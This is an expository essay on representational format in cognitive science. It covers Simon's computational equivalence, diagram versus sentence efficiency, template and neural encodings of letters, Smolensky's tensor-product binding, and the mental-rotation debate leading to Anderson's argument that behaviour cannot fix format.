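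The two records also differ in how much work a correction takes. If Ben grows taller than Dan, lengthening one line corrects every comparison with Ben. If the record is a set of statements, one for each pair of people, someone has to find and rewrite every statement that has become false. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo discuss a similar case, Elisabeth Camp's proposal about how female baboons keep track of rank. Families rank above or below each other, and so do the females within each family. If a baboon's record works like a family tree, moving one female changes all her relations at once, whereas a record like a set of sentences would need many separate changes.

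Lindsay reports a related hierarchy from Palmer of three kinds of isomorphism between a representation and what it represents. In a physical isomorphism, the representing and represented relations are the same, as when a scale model of a landscape represents differences in elevation by differences in elevation. A functional isomorphism requires only that the relations have the same algebraic structure. For example, colours on a map can represent elevation, provided that readers treat the colours as ordered. In a natural isomorphism, which lies between these two, the relations can differ but their constraints must be inherent, as when line length represents height. Every physical isomorphism is natural, and every natural one is functional.

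It is harder to say what makes a constraint inherent. Lindsay's program represents geometric figures by an array of pixels in a digital computer, with a fixed set of procedures for drawing figures and reading facts off them. He argues that such representations can count as natural isomorphisms even though they are digital. But a digital computer's memory can hold almost any pattern of numbers, and the figures conform to geometry only because the procedures do. By the same reasoning, the stored statements would be intrinsic if a procedure that no one could switch off added every consequence and rejected every contradiction. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic is therefore clear only once a theorist has said which procedures belong to the representation.

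People may also use features of a notation that its official rules ignore. Algebra is a standard example of extrinsic representation, in which only the order of the symbols is supposed to matter. In earlier work, Landy and Goldstone asked undergraduates whether equations such as n\*w + y\*b = y\*b + n\*w had to be true, and varied the spaces between the symbols. Wide spaces around the plus signs fit the rule that multiplication comes before addition, while wide spaces around the multiplication signs conflict with it. The students knew the rule, but the spacing interfered with their judgements. The 2007 paper examined how people write arithmetic by hand and type logic, and found substantial evidence that they also use space to represent structure, which makes their formulas partly diagrams.

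### A rectangle in three forms

Simon illustrated computational equivalence with a rectangle ABCD in which AB is twice as long as BC. E is the midpoint of AB and F the midpoint of CD, so the line EF cuts the rectangle into two squares. The diagonal AC cuts it into two triangles. The problem is to determine whether EF and AC meet inside the rectangle.

One form of the problem is a set of sentences plus axioms for plane geometry. A solver then has to prove that A and C lie on opposite sides of the line through E and F, infer that AC crosses that line, and show that the crossing point lies between E and F. Each claim needs its own derivation, even though it looks obvious. The proof also depends on AC being straight, because a curve from A to C could leave the rectangle and pass around E.

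Another form is a set of coordinates. Let D be (0, 0), C (2, 0), B (2, 1) and A (0, 1), which puts E at (1, 1) and F at (1, 0). Line EF is x = 1, and line AC is y = 1 − x/2. Substituting x = 1 gives y = 1/2, so the lines meet at (1, 1/2), which is inside the rectangle.

The remaining form is a drawing. A person draws the figure, looks at it, and sees the lines cross.

Simon holds that the three forms are informationally equivalent but far from computationally equivalent. In his view, people generally find the axioms hardest to use and the drawing easiest. However, the forms are informationally equivalent only if the reader disregards the rectangle's size and position, which the coordinates and any drawing specify but the sentences do not.

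Which format is easier to use depends on the question. Simon also asked people to imagine the rectangle without a drawing, add a line from B to F, and mark point H where it crosses the diagonal and point J at its midpoint. In his informal trials, most people could tell that JH is shorter than HF, but fewer than half could tell by how much. With coordinates, the answer takes a few lines of arithmetic. BF has the equation y = x − 1, so H is at (4/3, 1/3) and J is at (3/2, 1/2). Moving along the line from F to H increases x by 1/3, and moving from H to J increases it by 1/6, so HF is twice as long as JH.

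Simon's definition does not include the effort of translating one form into another, which can exceed the effort of solving the problem. Dirlich and colleagues discuss a puzzle from an intelligence test, a pattern of nine fields with the bottom right one missing. Each field contains a black square, which sits in the same position within its field as the field does within the whole pattern. Someone who numbers the rows and columns can state this as a pair of equations and deduce where the missing square belongs. But the equations are not obvious from the picture. Dirlich and colleagues think they look like a justification made up after finding the answer, and suggest that translating the picture into equations may take more intelligence than solving the puzzle.

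### Counting steps in the pulley problem

Larkin and Simon quantified such differences with a problem from mechanics. A weight W1 hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end of the rope helps to hold up a second weight, W2. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B is fixed to the ceiling, and pulley C also helps to hold up W2. The ropes and pulleys are weightless and frictionless, and nothing moves. The task is to find how heavy W2 is compared with W1.

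If W1 is 1, the rope over pulley A has a tension of 1 on both sides, so the rope that holds pulley A has a tension of 2. This rope continues over B and under C with the same tension, so it pulls C upwards with a force of 2 on each side, or 4 in all. W2 hangs from C and from the far end of the rope over A, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5. Larkin and Simon's program reaches this answer through the same seven inferences whether the problem is given as sentences or as a diagram.

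The two forms differ in how much the program has to search. In the sentential form, the problem is a list of 25 elements, such as "W1 hangs from rope p". The program goes down the list until it has found everything a rule of physics requires, and it adds each new result to the list. Some rules also require that something be absent. To conclude that the first rope carries all of W1, the program has to check that no other rope holds W1, so it examines all 25 elements. The seven inferences take 25, 7, 20, 19, 14, 22 and 31 examinations, a total of 138.

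In the diagrammatic form, the program stores each piece of information under a location. When it attends to a location, everything there is available at once, and it can move only to an adjacent location, of which there are never more than two. A few wrong moves are possible, but they fail immediately because a value is missing. Larkin and Simon give no corresponding total for this form, but they treat the seven inferences and the moves between neighbours as essentially all the work.

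The figure of 138 depends on the rule for searching the list. Larkin and Simon say that the program has to search in sequence unless someone adds an index. An index from each rope to the sentences that mention it would remove much of the search without changing the sentences. The count therefore compares an unindexed list with an indexed structure, and supports a conclusion about indexing more than about sentences. In a later experiment, people solved versions of the pulley problem up to six times more easily with diagrams than with equivalent sentences. A table that also arranged the information in space was no better overall than the sentences, so grouping by location probably does not fully explain the diagrams' advantage.

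### Explicit and buried information

The vision scientist David Marr described such differences in terms of what a representation makes explicit. Any notation makes some information easy to see and leaves other information for the reader to work out. His example was the writing of numbers. The decimal numeral 37 shows that the number consists of three tens and seven units, while the binary numeral 100101 shows that the same number is the sum of 32, 4 and 1. The Roman numeral XXXVII also shows the three tens, but it gives little help with multiplication. All three contain the same information about the number. A reader can see at a glance that 1000000 in binary is a power of two, but has to calculate to find this out from the decimal numeral 64.

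Geometry problems contain implicit information of the same kind. A sentence may state that a line crosses two parallel lines. Larkin and Simon point out that this creates eight angles the sentence does not mention, and a proof may depend on which of them are equal. A drawing of the three lines also shows the angles.

Whether information is explicit depends on the reader, because readers differ in what they can see in the same representation. Larkin and Simon use the example of an open file in chess, a column of empty squares that runs from a player's side of the board towards the opponent's. An expert sees the open file, whereas a beginner looking at the same board may see only one empty square after another. Similarly, someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman ones will struggle with Russian in Roman letters, although the change of alphabet removes almost no information.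 Waszek draws on the philosopher David Kirsh, who analyses explicitness, for an ordinary computer, as access in constant time, which means that retrieval time doesn't grow with the amount of data. On that account, information is explicit for a particular reader if that reader can get it quickly.

### What the fast operations leave out

Waszek's example of a university archive, which shelved its student files first by number and later by name, shows how the two arrangements compare if only speed matters. When the files are in numerical order, finding one by its number takes about as long for thousands of students as for three. Finding one by name may mean going through every file, so the time grows in proportion to the number of students. Shelving the files by name makes that search faster, but new files become harder to insert because the archivists can no longer put them at the end.

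But suppose the archivists don't want to move tens of thousands of files. They leave the shelves in numerical order and secretly compile an alphabetical index that gives each student's number. When the administration upstairs asks for Jane Doe's file, the archivists look up her number and fetch the file, and the administration can't tell that the shelves haven't changed.

Simon defined a representation by its data types and its primitive operations, meaning the ones that are fast. Waszek argues that the secret index would make the archive alphabetical by Simon's definition, since the same requests can be answered quickly. Simon sometimes seems to have wanted more, because he described a data type as a way of organising information in memory, such as a list. Waszek argues that this description gives him no further criterion he could use. If calling something a list means that the next item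 is quick to find, the description is still about fast operations. If it means that the memory explicitly encodes which item comes next, "explicitly" has to be explained in terms of quick access. If it means that each item is stored with the address of the next, the definition applies only to machines whose memory has addresses, whereas Simon wanted one that also covered brains and paper.

This matters most for drawings, because people can use one drawing in many ways. Larkin and Simon's diagrammatic structure makes it quick to find the ropes that touch a given pulley, but it doesn't model how a person might use the drawing to spot a symmetry or find the lowest weight. A table of neighbouring parts could make the ropes equally quick to find. In their geometry example, the program finds the angles through a long search that takes a lot of computation, but Larkin and Simon treat the result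 as something people see without effort. They exclude alternate interior angles because not everyone finds them obvious, although people with training see them easily.

Waszek concludes that Simon's method compares a diagram used in a particular way with sentences used in a particular way, rather than the diagram and the sentences themselves. The same drawing counts as two representations in Simon's sense if a novice and an expert use it differently, while a diagram and a table that serve the same requests count as one. This is a strong objection to the general claim that diagrams are more efficient than sentences, but it doesn't rule out comparisons for a fixed reader and task. Waszek also accepts that defining representations by operations is plausible in experimental psychology, where researchers observe only responses and their timing.

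Concrete equivalence requires the same elements and relations as well as the same fast operations. Archivists can find Jane Doe's file quickly with either the rearranged shelves or the secret index, but one uses the order of the shelves and the other uses a card with a number on it. Even the administration could tell the two apart by asking for a file by number, which the archivists can find quickly only if they have kept the old order. Concrete equivalence still depends on use, because operations are part of its definition, so two identical drawings are not concretely equivalent for two readers who do different things with them.

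### Format as a computational profile

Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo base their account of format on the states inside a system instead of the requests it can answer. They call the physical states that carry content vehicles, and identify them by the properties to which the system responds. An ordinary computer, for example, responds only to whether a voltage falls in the range for 0 or the range for 1, so finer differences in voltage are irrelevant. On their account, a format is a computational profile made up of inner constraints, which limit the values a vehicle can take, and outer constraints, which govern how the value of one vehicle restricts the values of others.

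They compare vehicles to the limbs of an action figure. On a cheap toy, an arm may stop in only two positions, which is an inner constraint. Moving one leg may also move the other, which is an outer constraint. These constraints determine which poses a child can put the toy in, just as a computational profile determines which transformations a system can perform on its representations.

The records of height differ in the same terms. A line can take many lengths, and changing one line doesn't change the others. A stored statement is either present or absent, and a rule against contradictions creates an outer constraint, since storing "Dan is taller than Ben" excludes "Ben is taller than Dan". The extrinsic record needs constraints between vehicles to capture the logic of "taller than", but the lines need none because any set of lengths is already in a consistent order.

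Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo's main example is a system of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Researchers often describe this system as a map in the head, but neighbouring cells do not stand for neighbouring places. Instead, nearness corresponds to the tendency of activity in one cell to bring about activity in cells for nearby places. The inner constraints are the firing rates that later stages of processing can tell apart, and the outer constraints are the probabilities with which one cell's rate limits the rates of others. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo call the result a partially connected stochastic array. This description does not refer to space, and they cite evidence that the same system also handles "distances" between abstract concepts. They regard the comparison with maps as misleading because a paper map has no such element of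 chance.

This account avoids part of Waszek's difficulty. Two systems that answer the same requests equally fast can have different profiles, so the format is more than a list of fast operations. For a state inside a brain or a computer, the user is the rest of the system, whose sensitivities a researcher can study. How the representation is used is then a fact to be discovered rather than an outside reader's choice.

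Waszek's objection was about drawings and sentences on paper. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo's account doesn't answer it, because they exclude such public representations. They argue that the formats of public representations depend on social conventions and on the aims and abilities of interpreters, which a theory of the mind's own representations can't take for granted.

Within a system, format can still depend on how signals are used. One group of neurons may send signals to two others, one of which responds to how often the cells fire and the other to the precise timing. The vehicles, and so the format, would then differ between the two receivers. The boundary of the system also matters. The archive's profile differs from that of an archive with alphabetical shelves if the description includes the shelves and the index, but it may not if the description covers only requests and deliveries.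 Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo accept that formats have fuzzy boundaries, and that how finely to divide them depends on what a researcher wants to explain. Two systems of place cells with slightly different firing rates could count as having the same format in a study of navigation but different formats in a study of how precisely each can represent a position.

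## Templates, feature lists, propositional networks and neural networks compared

Most proposals about how a mind or a machine represents patterns belong to one of four families. A template is a cell-by-cell copy of the pattern. A feature list names properties of the pattern, such as having a horizontal bar. A propositional network has nodes for things and labelled links for the relations between them, as in Bobrow's semantic network of the black square. A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. It represents a pattern by its activations, the numbers its units take while the network processes the pattern.

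The families also differ in how they match a new pattern against a stored one. With templates, a program lays one grid over the other and counts the cells that agree. With feature lists, it extracts the features of the new pattern and counts how many are on the stored list. Bobrow calls a comparison parametric if it yields a degree of fit, and syntactic if the two forms have to be identical. Propositional networks often require more work, because the program has to pair the nodes of the two networks before it can compare their links. If each network has five unlabelled nodes, there are 120 ways to pair them, though labels usually exclude most of these. In a neural network, each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections and adds up the products, without any search. The weights therefore determine which patterns activate the unit most.

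### Two letters in four formats

A three-by-three grid can represent letters, with 1 for a dark cell and 0 for a light one. T has the rows 111, 010 and 010, and L has the rows 100, 100 and 111.

A template covering all nine cells distinguishes the letters, which match in only three cells. It also distinguishes all 512 patterns the grid allows, because each pattern has its own template.

Suppose a feature list records only which bars a pattern contains, without their locations. T and L then have the same list, one horizontal bar and one vertical bar, each of length 3, so this encoding merges the two letters. It merges all nine patterns made of one full row and one full column: four L-shapes, four T-shapes and a plus sign.

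A propositional network can have a node for each bar and a link that records where they meet. In T, the top of the vertical bar meets the middle of the horizontal bar. In L, the bottom of the vertical bar meets the left end of the horizontal bar. The network therefore separates the letters again. The bars can meet at any of three places on each bar, which gives nine patterns, and the network separates all of them.

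In the simplest neural encoding, a single unit receives input from every cell with a weight of 1. Its activation is 5 for all 126 patterns with five dark cells, including T and L, so it cannot tell these patterns apart.

A layer of several units can preserve information that a single sum loses. Let x be the left cell of the middle row and y the centre cell. One unit computes x + y and another computes x − y. T has x = 0 and y = 1, so its activations are (1, −1). L has x = 1 and y = 0, so its activations are (1, 1). A reader can always recover both cells, because x is half the sum of the two activations and y is half their difference. But neither unit represents a single cell. When the first unit's activation is 1, exactly one of the two cells is dark, but it could be either. When the second unit's activation is 0, the cells match, but they could both be dark or both be light.

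The same is possible for the whole grid with nine units that each add up all the cells except a different one. For T, a unit that omits a dark cell has an activation of 4, and one that omits a light cell has an activation of 5. Each cell contributes to eight units, so dividing the sum of all nine activations by 8 gives the number of dark cells. Subtracting a unit's activation from that number gives the value of the cell it omits, which is 1 for dark and 0 for light. The layer therefore preserves all the information in the grid, although each activation depends on eight cells.

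### Information content belongs to the encoding scheme

Templates can also discard information, and feature lists can also keep locations. A template that checks only the top left and bottom middle cells cannot distinguish T from L, because both cells are dark in both letters. A feature list that includes "horizontal bar in the top row" can distinguish them. Bobrow's third record of the black square is also a feature list that keeps location. It gives the square's size, colour and orientation, and a link attaches the list to a point on a grid.

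Propositional networks vary in the same way. If the link between the bars records only that they meet, the network represents all nine patterns identically. If the link records whether they meet end to end, end to middle or middle to middle, the network sorts the patterns into L-shapes, T-shapes and the plus sign.

Even a single neural unit can represent the whole grid. If the cells are weighted 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, row by row from the top left, the unit's activation equals the pattern's value as a binary number. T gives 466, L gives 295, and every other pattern gives a different number. This works only if later stages can distinguish 512 levels of activation.

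Only a particular encoding scheme therefore has a fixed information content, because a family of formats has no definite partition. The nine-cell template and the unit with doubling weights have the same partition, so they are informationally equivalent, but they differ greatly in use. To tell from 466 whether the centre cell is dark, a reader has to divide by 16, drop the remainder and check whether the result, 29, is odd. On the template, the reader looks at the cell.

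One scheme can also combine several families. Palmer proposed a hierarchical network for visual patterns, illustrated with a triangle joined to a rectangle. The top node represents the whole figure, the nodes below it represent the two shapes, and further levels represent lines and points. The side that the shapes share belongs to both, so the structure is a network, not a tree. Each node could hold a feature list, a set of propositions or a small template. If the lowest level includes every point, it corresponds to what psychologists call an analog representation, which works like a picture. The network then contains everything in the picture, even though its form is propositional.

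The network can even contain more information than the template. A person can see the T as a row of three cells with two more hanging from it, or as a column of three cells with one more on each side of its top cell. These groupings give different networks for the same dark cells. Palmer argues more generally that grouping is a property of the representation, not the stimulus, so the same stimulus can be grouped in different ways. If a system can choose between groupings, its network is finer than the template, just as the stored interpretation of the Necker cube is finer than the drawing.

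Palmer wanted nodes for wholes as well as parts because wholes have properties that their parts lack. A row of points has a length and an orientation, but a single point has neither. Three lines that form a triangle enclose an area, which none of them does alone. A system that represents such properties explicitly needs something to attach them to, such as a node for the whole.

### Cheap and costly operations

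The table compares four schemes: a template of cells, a list of features without their locations, a propositional network of parts and relations, and a layer of units that compute weighted sums of the cells' values.

| Task | Template | Feature list | Propositional network | Neural layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a shifted pattern | costly: compare at every position | free, but the position is lost | cheap if the links give relative positions | costly unless units at different positions share weights |
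| Rotate a pattern | costly: move every dark cell | cheap: change the direction of each bar | cheap for figures with few parts | costly: many activations may change |
| Accept a partial match | cheap: count agreeing cells | cheap, but a small gap can remove a whole feature | costly: find corresponding nodes | cheap: compute the usual sums |
| Answer part-whole questions | costly: search the cells | cheap for which parts are present, impossible for how they fit | cheap: follow the links | costly: needs further units |
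| Tell "A above B" from "B above A" | cheap: the cells differ | impossible | cheap: follow the links | impossible if it only adds a pattern for A to one for B |

Shifts are a serious problem for templates. Suppose the grid has a fourth column and the T moves one column to the right. The shifted T agrees with the original in 6 of the 12 cells, and so does an L that has not moved. Comparing the patterns only in place therefore can't distinguish a shifted T from a different letter, so a program has to slide the template across the grid. The list of unlocated bars stays the same when the letter moves, so it avoids this problem but can't be used to find the letter.

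Bobrow compares how long an obvious implementation of rotation would take with each of his three records of the square. With the grid of cells, the time would be proportional to the number of dark cells, and with the semantic network, to the number of line endpoints. With the located feature list, the time would be the same for every figure, because only the orientation value changes. But that list doesn't show how far an object extends on the grid, so a program could move two objects next to each other without detecting that they overlap.

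Recording the relations between an object's parts helps a system recognise the object when it is rotated. In Palmer's scheme for a face, the network stores the orientation of the face and of each eye relative to the ground, along with the relations between these orientations. These relations stay the same when the whole face tilts by 45 degrees, so in principle the system can recognise the face at any angle. Palmer kept the orientations relative to the ground because people recognise some things, such as a particular person's face, poorly at unusual angles. In his account, these orientations help to suggest what an object might be, and the suggestions are less useful when the object is tilted.

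Templates are better suited to partial matching. A T without its bottom cell matches the full T in 8 of 9 cells and the L in only 2. In the feature list, removing that cell shortens the vertical bar to two cells, so the feature "vertical bar of length 3" no longer applies.

Propositional networks have a further difficulty, because they can represent the same fact in different forms. Bobrow's example is "John sold the boat to Bill" and "Bill bought the boat from John". "A is above B" and "B is below A" are a similar pair. A program can use rules to convert one form into the other when comparing statements, or it can translate every statement into a small fixed vocabulary before storing it. Bobrow notes that the second method makes some matches harder. If "killed" becomes a chain of basic acts and states, the program later has to recognise the whole chain.

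For part-whole questions, some evidence suggests that people store parts and not just cells. Palmer showed people two separated pieces of a figure and asked them to imagine moving the right piece onto the left one. This took about two seconds when the pieces were natural parts of the resulting figure and about five when they cut across its natural parts. Moving a template would take the same time in both cases. However, Palmer did not claim to know exactly what people do in this task, and a system that stored templates and grouped the cells afterwards could show the same difference.

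### Superposed storage

A neural network can store several patterns in the same connections, which is called superposed storage. For example, the nine cells could feed two output units that should respond to T with the label (1, 1) and to L with the label (1, −1). The weight of the connection from a cell to an output unit is the sum of two products, one for each letter. Each product is the cell's value in that letter times the value that the letter's label assigns to the unit. Cells that are dark in both letters get the weights 2 and 0, cells dark only in T get 1 and 1, and cells dark only in L get 1 and −1.

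When T appears, the outputs are (7, 3), and when L appears they are (7, −3). The sign of the second output identifies the letter. The two dark cells that T and L share cause interference. If the letters had no dark cells in common, the outputs would be (5, 5) and (5, −5), exact multiples of the labels.

The network can still distinguish the letters when part of the input is missing or a connection fails. A T without its bottom cell gives (5, 3), which still identifies it as a T. If the connection from the centre cell to the second output unit fails, T gives (7, 2) and L still gives (7, −3). The weights from the cells that T and L share are sums for both letters, so no group of connections holds T alone. With a separate template for each letter, T could be deleted without affecting L. A drawback of the network is that interference tends to increase as it stores more overlapping patterns.

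### Binding fillers to roles

Superposition causes problems when order matters. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that represents a sentence by adding together a vector, or list of numbers, for each word. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then have the same representation, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum. This is an example of what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, the difficulty of representing which element occupies which position as well as which elements are present.

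Adding features for combinations, such as "A on top" and "B underneath", lets a feature list distinguish "A above B" from "B above A". This fails when there are two relations at once, as Fodor and Pylyshyn point out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a critique of neural-network theories of the mind. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would have the features John as agent, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, Sally as patient, loving and hating. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary would have exactly the same features. A separate feature for each complete combination would avoid the problem, but the system would then need about as many features as a language has sentences.

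A propositional network avoids this by using a separate node for each relation, linked to the things it relates. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky shows how a neural network could achieve something similar. He first considers the simplest solution, a separate unit for every element in every position. For four-letter strings this takes 26 × 4 = 104 units, of which only four are active at a time. The network also has a rigid limit on string length, and it can't exploit similarities between letters.

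Smolensky's more general method divides a structure into roles, which are positions such as "upper" and "lower", and fillers, which are the elements that occupy them. Each role and each filler has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network forms their tensor product f ⊗ r, a table that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. It then adds the tables for all the bindings:

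representation = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

For example, let A be (1, 2) and B be (3, 1), and let the upper role be (1, 1) and the lower role (1, −1). In the table for "A above B", the first column is A + B = (4, 3) and the second is A − B = (−2, 1). For "B above A", the first column is again (4, 3), but the second is B − A = (2, −1). Only the second column distinguishes the two arrangements, because the first is the same as plain addition. The earlier layer that turned x and y into x + y and x − y used the same scheme, with single cells instead of vectors.

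We can recover the upper element by multiplying each column by the corresponding number in the upper role, adding the results and dividing by 2. This gives ½[(4, 3) + (−2, 1)] = (1, 2), which is A. The same procedure with the lower role gives ½[(4, 3) − (−2, 1)] = (3, 1), which is B. Smolensky notes that exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

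With two numbers per role, at most two roles can be linearly independent. If a third element C takes a middle role with the vector (1, 0), the procedure for the upper role gives A plus half of C. A memory with two slots would have no room for C, but this one can still store it, though the output is a blend. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation and counts it as an advantage.

Roles can have structure. For example, the role "agent of the first clause" can be the tensor product of "agent" and "first clause". The network can then distinguish who loves whom from who hates whom without a new basic feature for every combination. Smolensky finds a similar structure in an earlier model of English past tenses, in which the role of the vowel in "week" combines the sounds on either side.

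### A rival to symbols or an implementation of them

A neural network that encodes "A above B" by binding fillers to roles may seem to be a symbol system in another form. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if a network's representations have no parts that are themselves representations, the network can't explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If the representations do have such parts, and the network's processes are sensitive to them, they argued, the network merely implements a symbol system. It then shows how a brain might realise thought but doesn't change the theory of what thought is.

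Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that spreading a representation over many units doesn't avoid this choice. An ordinary computer may also store neighbouring symbols far apart in memory, and nobody takes this as evidence that it doesn't use symbols. Overlapping features don't make a representation structured either. The concept of a cup may involve the feature "has a handle", but this feature is not part of "cup" in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

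Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that many researchers had already tried to build structured representations into neural networks, so structure can't be the main point of disagreement. The remaining candidate is the operations performed on those structures. Smolensky expects a network to process a whole structure at once, with many units adjusting to each other in parallel. He distinguishes this method from attempts to make a network carry out symbolic steps one at a time.

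The example of A and B shows how the operations can differ. To exchange the two letters, a conventional program would read both and write each in the other's place. In the tensor-product representation, changing the sign of the second column turns (−2, 1) into (2, −1), which exchanges the letters without extracting either. The table and the formula "A above B" are informationally equivalent for a reader who has the role and filler vectors, but they are not concretely equivalent.

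A defender of symbols can answer that the rule "exchange the upper and the lower element" still describes the result exactly, and that the change of sign is only how this machine carries out the rule. This answer is reasonable for this operation but weaker when the memory is overloaded, because no rule for exchanging symbols predicts that a reader will recover A plus half of C. Fodor and Pylyshyn would attribute such an error to the medium, since they hold that behaviour always results from an interaction between symbols and the system that realises them. The disagreement is then over whether a theory of thought has to explain such errors or can leave them to a theory of the hardware.

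Researchers can now investigate this in trained networks. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of a small network to reverse lists of letters. They fitted a tensor-product formula to the vectors that encoded the lists, then replaced those vectors with the formula's output. In a range of networks, including seven large language models, such replacements changed behaviour little or not at all. The researchers could also edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

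The formula also worked for new combinations. After the researchers fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still predicted the representations of sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This suggests that the networks combine words with roles systematically, without the separate feature for each pair that Fodor and Pylyshyn feared they would need. The result is good evidence of symbolic structure in the representations. But the method leaves the part of the network that reads the representations unchanged, so it doesn't show that this part follows the steps of a symbolic program.

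In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that the role of neural networks probably lies between implementing symbols and replacing them. They use symbols to describe the problems a mind has to solve, such as judging whether an argument is valid, and neural networks to describe how the mind approximates the solutions. Both people and language models let their knowledge of the world interfere with judgements of logical validity. Griffiths and colleagues see such deviations as a reason to expect that networks trained on symbolic tasks will describe human thinking more precisely than purely symbolic models, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn could still attribute the deviations to the medium that implements the symbols.

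## Whether behaviour can reveal the format

McCoy and colleagues could examine the vectors inside their networks, but a psychologist studying how a person represents a letter usually has only the person's answers, errors and response times. In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether such evidence could ever show which format a mind uses, and mental imagery was their test case.

All sides accepted that people experience picturing things, but they disagreed about the representation behind that experience. Allan Paivio, Stephen Kosslyn, Roger Shepard and others held that it is spatial and specific to vision. Zenon Pylyshyn, Gordon Bower, John Anderson and others held that the mind encodes what people see and what they read in one abstract, propositional format. A proposition in this sense is true or false, has a structure that follows explicit rules, and is more abstract than any sentence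 that expresses it. Waszek points out that both sides of the main dispute thought of the mind as a symbol system, which was possible because a computer can store an array of pixels as symbols too. Simon, who defined forms of representation by their fast operations, left the question to experiment.

Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) explain that any part of a picture-like image represents a part of the object, so the rear of an image of a car represents the rear of the car. By contrast, the word "my" is part of the phrase "my car" but represents no part of the car. A picture-like image also has to show a shape at some size and in some orientation, whereas a description can give the shape without either.

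### Shepard and Metzler's rotation experiment

The best-known evidence for picture-like images came from *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971). Eight adults each saw 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing showed an object made of ten cubes joined face to face, with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the objects had the same shape and their orientations differed by 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a rotated mirror image of the other, so no rotation could align them. Shepard and Metzler used mirror images so that participants could not answer by spotting a distinctive feature of one object. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

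For matching objects, participants took about one second to respond when the orientations were the same. This rose linearly to between four and six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. On average, each extra second corresponded to about 60 degrees, and only 3.2 per cent of responses were wrong. All the participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

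Rotations in depth change the drawing in a much more complex way than rotations in the plane of the page, but they took no longer. This suggests that participants worked with the three-dimensional objects rather than the flat drawings. When they knew the axis and direction of the rotation in advance, their times fell by no more than 20 per cent. Shepard and Metzler tentatively concluded that the rotation itself might account for about 80 per cent of a typical response time.

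According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*, Just and Carpenter offered another explanation after tracking people's eyes during a version of the task. They argued that larger angles took longer because people looked back and forth between the two drawings more often. But Cooper and Shepard had already shown people a single tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. The time still rose with the angle, although less neatly, even though there was no second drawing to look at.

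These results are good evidence for a process that takes longer for larger angles, but they don't show what the process operates on. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, pointed out that a propositional model could produce the same times by describing the object's shape and orientation and changing the stated orientation in small steps. Kosslyn and Pomerantz had objected that a half turn should be especially easy in such a model, because it could exchange "left" with "right" and "top" with "bottom". Anderson replied that a computer can also turn an array of points by 180 degrees as easily as by one degree. Both models need a further assumption to make the rotation gradual.

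### Anderson's argument

Anderson had been on the propositional side, but he concluded that behaviour could not decide between the two formats. His argument has five steps:

1. A representation produces no behaviour by itself. Predictions come from a representation together with an encoding process E that forms it from a stimulus, a process T that transforms it, and a decoding process D that turns it into a response.
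2. An observer of behaviour sees only the stimuli, the responses and their times.
3. There is a one-to-one mapping f from the states of the original format to states of the other format. An algorithm can compute f and its inverse f⁻¹, and for every stimulus f links the two encodings. Anderson calls this condition the preservation of internal distinctions.
4. Whatever the original processes are, the other format can imitate them. To imitate T, the imitator translates its state into the original format, applies T and translates the result back. To imitate D, it translates its state into the original format and applies D.
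5. The imitator can complete each of these steps in the same time as the original.

Both models therefore give the same responses to the same stimuli at the same times. The imitating processes are T\* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ and D\* = D ∘ f⁻¹, where the rightmost operation is applied first. If the original model is in state x, the imitator is in state f(x), and its response is D\*(T\*(f(x))) = D(T(x)), because each f⁻¹ cancels the f applied just before it.

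Suppose one machine stores a three-by-three letter as a grid of nine cells. Each second it turns the grid a quarter turn clockwise. It answers "yes" as soon as the grid matches an upright T, and "no" if it still doesn't match after three turns. A second machine stores the letter as one number, the activation of the single unit with doubling weights. To make a turn, it converts the number into a grid, turns the grid and converts it back. It answers "yes" when the number is 466, the value for an upright T. The table shows what happens when both machines receive an upside-down T.

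| | Grid machine (rows from the top) | Number machine |
|---|---|---|
| After encoding | 010, 010, 111 | 151 |
| After one turn | 100, 111, 100 | 316 |
| After two turns | 111, 010, 010 | 466 |
| Response | "yes" after two seconds | "yes" after two seconds |

If a turn takes each machine one second, both machines take one second when the stem of the T points right and three seconds when it points left. Both reject an L after three turns. Under that assumption, no test of this kind can show which machine is which.

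Whether one format can imitate another depends on the information in each. A machine that stored only a list of bars without their locations would have the same list for T and L, so it would have to give both the same answer. An observer could rule out this format if the machine answered differently for the two letters. Behaviour can therefore reveal distinctions that a representation must preserve. A finer format can imitate a coarser one by ignoring some distinctions, but two formats can imitate each other in every task only if they are informationally equivalent.

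### Whether the mapping exists

Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn published critiques. Between them, they argued that the mapping does not always exist, that imitation can take extra time, and that a model which needs a translation explains behaviour less well. Anderson answered them in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979), though his original paper had already dealt with versions of these objections.

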